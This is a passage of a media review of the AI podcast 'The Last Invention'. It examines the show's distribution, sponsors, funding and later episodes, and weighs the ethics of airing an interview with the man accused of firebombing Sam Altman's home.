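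Weekly release gives listeners time to recommend a series while it is still running, which suited Mills's hope of reaching newcomers. It also exposes the same people to the sponsors on seven different days. But some listeners stop following a series between episodes, and the missed week made this more likely. It fell between the end of the history and the doomers' episode, so people who had just heard Hinton and Bengio become frightened waited two weeks to hear anyone argue about what to do. Longview gave no reason in its episode notes, but the team may have wanted a pause between the two halves or more time to finish the second. The number of episodes was already settled, because Harris's page for Longview's series advertised eight on 2 October.

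### Reaching an audience

The series is free. Longview uses Megaphone, a hosting company owned by Spotify, which stores the audio and supplies the feed. But a new feed starts with no subscribers, so Longview relied on feed drops, in which one podcast publishes an episode of another to reach its audience. There were three in the first four days:

- Harris released the first episode on 2 October as number 435 of his own podcast, *Making Sense*.
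- Longview put it in the feed of its older show, *Reflector*, on 3 October.
- *Blocked and Reported*, a podcast about internet controversies hosted by Katie Herzog and Jesse Singal, carried it on 5 October.

Mills and Boll had pitched the series to Tangle months earlier, so they were probably planning this kind of help well before the launch.

Harris is also a guest in episodes 1 and 2, so his recommendation isn't independent. Herzog had a connection to the company too. The notes to the *Reflector* feed drop, which came two days before *Blocked and Reported* carried the series, include a link to order Herzog's new book. Small podcasts often do each other such favours, which doesn't mean that anyone paid.

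The feed drops were probably better at reaching keen podcast listeners than people who knew nothing about AI. Harris has warned about superintelligence since at least 2016, so many of his regular listeners must have already known the basic argument. The series needed those listeners to pass it on, as Harris asked them to, to reach the newcomers Mills had in mind.

Nobody outside Longview can say how well this worked. The trade newsletter Podnews counts 1,757 ratings for Longview's podcast on three services, so at least several hundred people rated it. Ratings are a poor guide to audience size, because the share of listeners who leave one varies a lot from show to show. Longview should have a much better idea, since Megaphone counts downloads for its customers.

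### Sponsors, members and other money

Longview named two sponsors in the notes to all eight episodes, Ground News and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). Ground News, a service that shows how outlets across the political spectrum cover the same story, offered listeners 40% off through a web address made for the series. FIRE is an American non-profit that campaigns and litigates for free speech. Longview stopped naming FIRE after episode 8 but kept naming Ground News until "The AI Skeptics" in February 2026. It named no sponsor for the two April episodes.

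Neither sponsor builds AI, which is reassuring in a series about AI companies. But FIRE has a stake in part of the subject, because it opposes AI laws that it thinks restrict speech, and the series covers people who want much stricter laws. Nothing suggests that this affected the reporting. The accelerationists, whose views on regulation are closest to FIRE's, got no more time than the other camps.

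Megaphone can also insert advertisements when someone downloads an episode, and choose them by the listener's device or rough location. Podnews reports that Megaphone offers this service, but not that Longview uses it. There are some hints that it does. The download links pass through Magellan AI, a company that measures podcast advertising. Timestamps in the links show that someone updated the audio files for all eight episodes and the Klein interview within about six minutes on 20 February 2026. A change to the advertising or tracking would explain this better than nine corrections at once.

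Longview has invited listeners to become paying members since the first episode. The episode notes don't give the price, and for most of the first year they mention no benefit beyond supporting the work. By April 2026 the membership link led to Supercast, which sells podcast subscriptions. In September Longview offered members all three parts of a new series at once, while other listeners got one part a week.

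A third kind of income appeared in July 2026, when Longview advertised a free trial of Waking Up, Harris's meditation app, and disclosed that it earns a commission on new subscriptions. The offer came nine months after Harris helped launch *The Last Invention* and accompanied a different show, so it isn't a reason to distrust the original episodes. If Harris appears as a guest again, though, Longview should mention the arrangement.

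None of this explains who paid for the reporting, since sponsorship and membership money mostly arrives once a show is out. The series credits seven people for reporting and production, and the work took Mills to California and, with Warner, to Geneva. Mills and Boll had also paused payments from *Reflector*'s supporters shortly before the busiest months of reporting. They may have used savings, advances from sponsors or an investor's money. Longview doesn't mention owners, investors or donors in its description of itself, and the name Rockwell on the hosting account doesn't indicate a backer.

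AI companies, their investors and the charities that fund AI safety work all have money and strong views in the debate over AI, so listeners have a reasonable interest in whether any of them has ever given Longview money. Longview could settle the matter by disclosing this.

### From a limited series to a general feed

Harris had described the series as a limited run, but Longview went on using the feed after episode 8.

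| Date | Episode | Minutes | Main credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Ezra Klein interview | 62 | Mills, Phelps-Roper, Boll, Andrews, Mannello |
| 27 January 2026 | Steve Bannon interview | 52 | The same five and Carmen Hilbert |
| 20 February 2026 | "The AI Skeptics" | 76 | Mills, Boll, Andrews, Mannello, Hilbert |
| 9 April 2026 | "Wetwear" | 40 | Warner, Mills, Simon Adler, Boll |
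| 16 April 2026 | Daniel Moreno-Gama interview | 20 | Mills, Adler, Boll, Andrews, Mannello, Hilbert |
| 20 July 2026 | *Book Keeper*, first episode | 53 | Phelps-Roper (host), Boll (producer), Mills and Sarah Hepola (editing) |
| 10, 17 and 24 September 2026 | *Street Fight*, three parts | 43, 38 and 51 | Emma Pettit (reporter); Mills, Mannello, Boll, Adler (producers) |

The first two additions filled a gap, because the original episodes are about a quarrel inside the technology world and cover less of what American politicians might do with it. Klein is influential on the American left. Bannon and Joe Allen, the technology editor of Bannon's programme *War Room*, made the populist right's case. They want to break up the big technology companies, force AI laboratories to be open about their work, and stop Washington from overriding state AI laws. Bannon would probably agree with the doomers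 about slowing down, but as much because of jobs and the power of a few rich men as because of extinction.

"Wetwear" is further from the main story. Warner visits the laboratory of Hon Weng Chong, an Australian engineer whose company, Cortical Labs, grows human neurons in a dish and uses reward and punishment to train them to play the video game Pong. The episode also considers whether AGI might come through a robot's skin rather than its brain. Longview had made it for *Reflector*, and its appearance in the feed of *The Last Invention* suggests that the company had begun to treat its feeds as interchangeable.

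By the summer, the feed of *The Last Invention* also carried shows on other subjects. Longview shared only the first episode of *Book Keeper*, a show in which Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church more than ten years ago, goes back to the Bible as a non-believer, but it released all of *Street Fight*, a series about homelessness. The reason was probably commercial, since people who already follow a feed receive whatever the owner adds to it, while a new show has to find its listeners from nothing. The drawback is that a newcomer who opens a podcast about AI now finds three episodes about homelessness at the top.

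*Street Fight* follows the same plan as *The Last Invention*, with the history first and the rival camps last. Its credits are more informative because they separate the reporter from the producers. *Book Keeper* also names two editors. Longview did neither for the original eight episodes.

### The interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama

The most newsworthy of the later episodes drew on an interview Mills did with Daniel Moreno-Gama in late January 2026. On 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Police arrested Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

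Mills told the story in a post for Longview's subscribers. While working on an episode, the team had found Moreno-Gama in a Discord group called Stop AI, where he used the name Butlerian Jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He was asking whether the group would ban him for talking about violence. When a reporter asked him privately what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering a health insurance executive. He then agreed to a recorded interview.

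He was more guarded in the interview. Mills asked whether people should stop human extinction by whatever means necessary, and he answered "no comment" after a long pause. When Mills asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". He said he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that so many people could excuse it.

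Longview released a 20-minute edited version six days after the attack, and a longer version of Mills's post appeared in The Free Press. Mills gave two main reasons for airing it. Moreno-Gama's lawyer had said that his client was autistic and in a mental health crisis, and Mills wanted listeners to judge Moreno-Gama's state of mind in January for themselves. Mills also thought the attack might be the start of a trend, because many leading researchers share the fear of extinction and many young people blame AI for their trouble finding work.

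The second reason is better, because it is useful to hear how someone gets from a widely shared worry to talk of killing, and a written summary would lose the pauses. The first reason is weak. Mills found him "earnest" and "cogent", but a remote conversation in January is weak evidence of whether he was psychotic in April, which may matter a great deal in court.

There is also a case against airing the interview at all. By Mills's own account, police said Moreno-Gama was carrying a manifesto meant to inspire imitators, and people online were already calling for more attacks. An episode built around his voice gives him some of the attention he seems to have wanted. Longview reduced the risk by linking to a statement from Pause AI, which campaigns against the AI race and condemned the attack. But the title, "Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words", presents his guilt as settled before he had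 entered a plea. The Free Press's headline called him "the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman", which was just as striking and more accurate.

The team's conduct between January and April is harder to judge. Moreno-Gama had told a reporter in writing that he was interested in killing executives. Mills doesn't mention warning the police, OpenAI or anyone else, or considering it. There are reasons not to warn anyone. The threat named nobody, Moreno-Gama backed away from it on tape, and extremists will stop talking to reporters who pass on what they hear. Still, Mills should have told listeners how the team weighed this, since many will wonder about it first.

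In the interview, Moreno-Gama also said that Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy had persuaded him, and that their opponents mostly lacked good answers. Tegmark and Leahy are guests in *The Last Invention*. That doesn't make them or Longview responsible for the attack, which Yudkowsky strongly condemned, but it is another reason to regret that the original episodes left out the people who doubt AGI is coming.

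The criminal case was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026. KQED's *Suspect was in apparent mental health crisis* lists two federal charges, over explosives and an unregistered firearm, in addition to the state charges. According to The Next Web (2026), the defendant pleaded not guilty on 5 May to two counts of attempted murder and nine other state charges, which carry from 19 years to life in prison. His lawyer called the incident "a property crime, at best". Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking in June for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

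The court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. The defence isn't seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.
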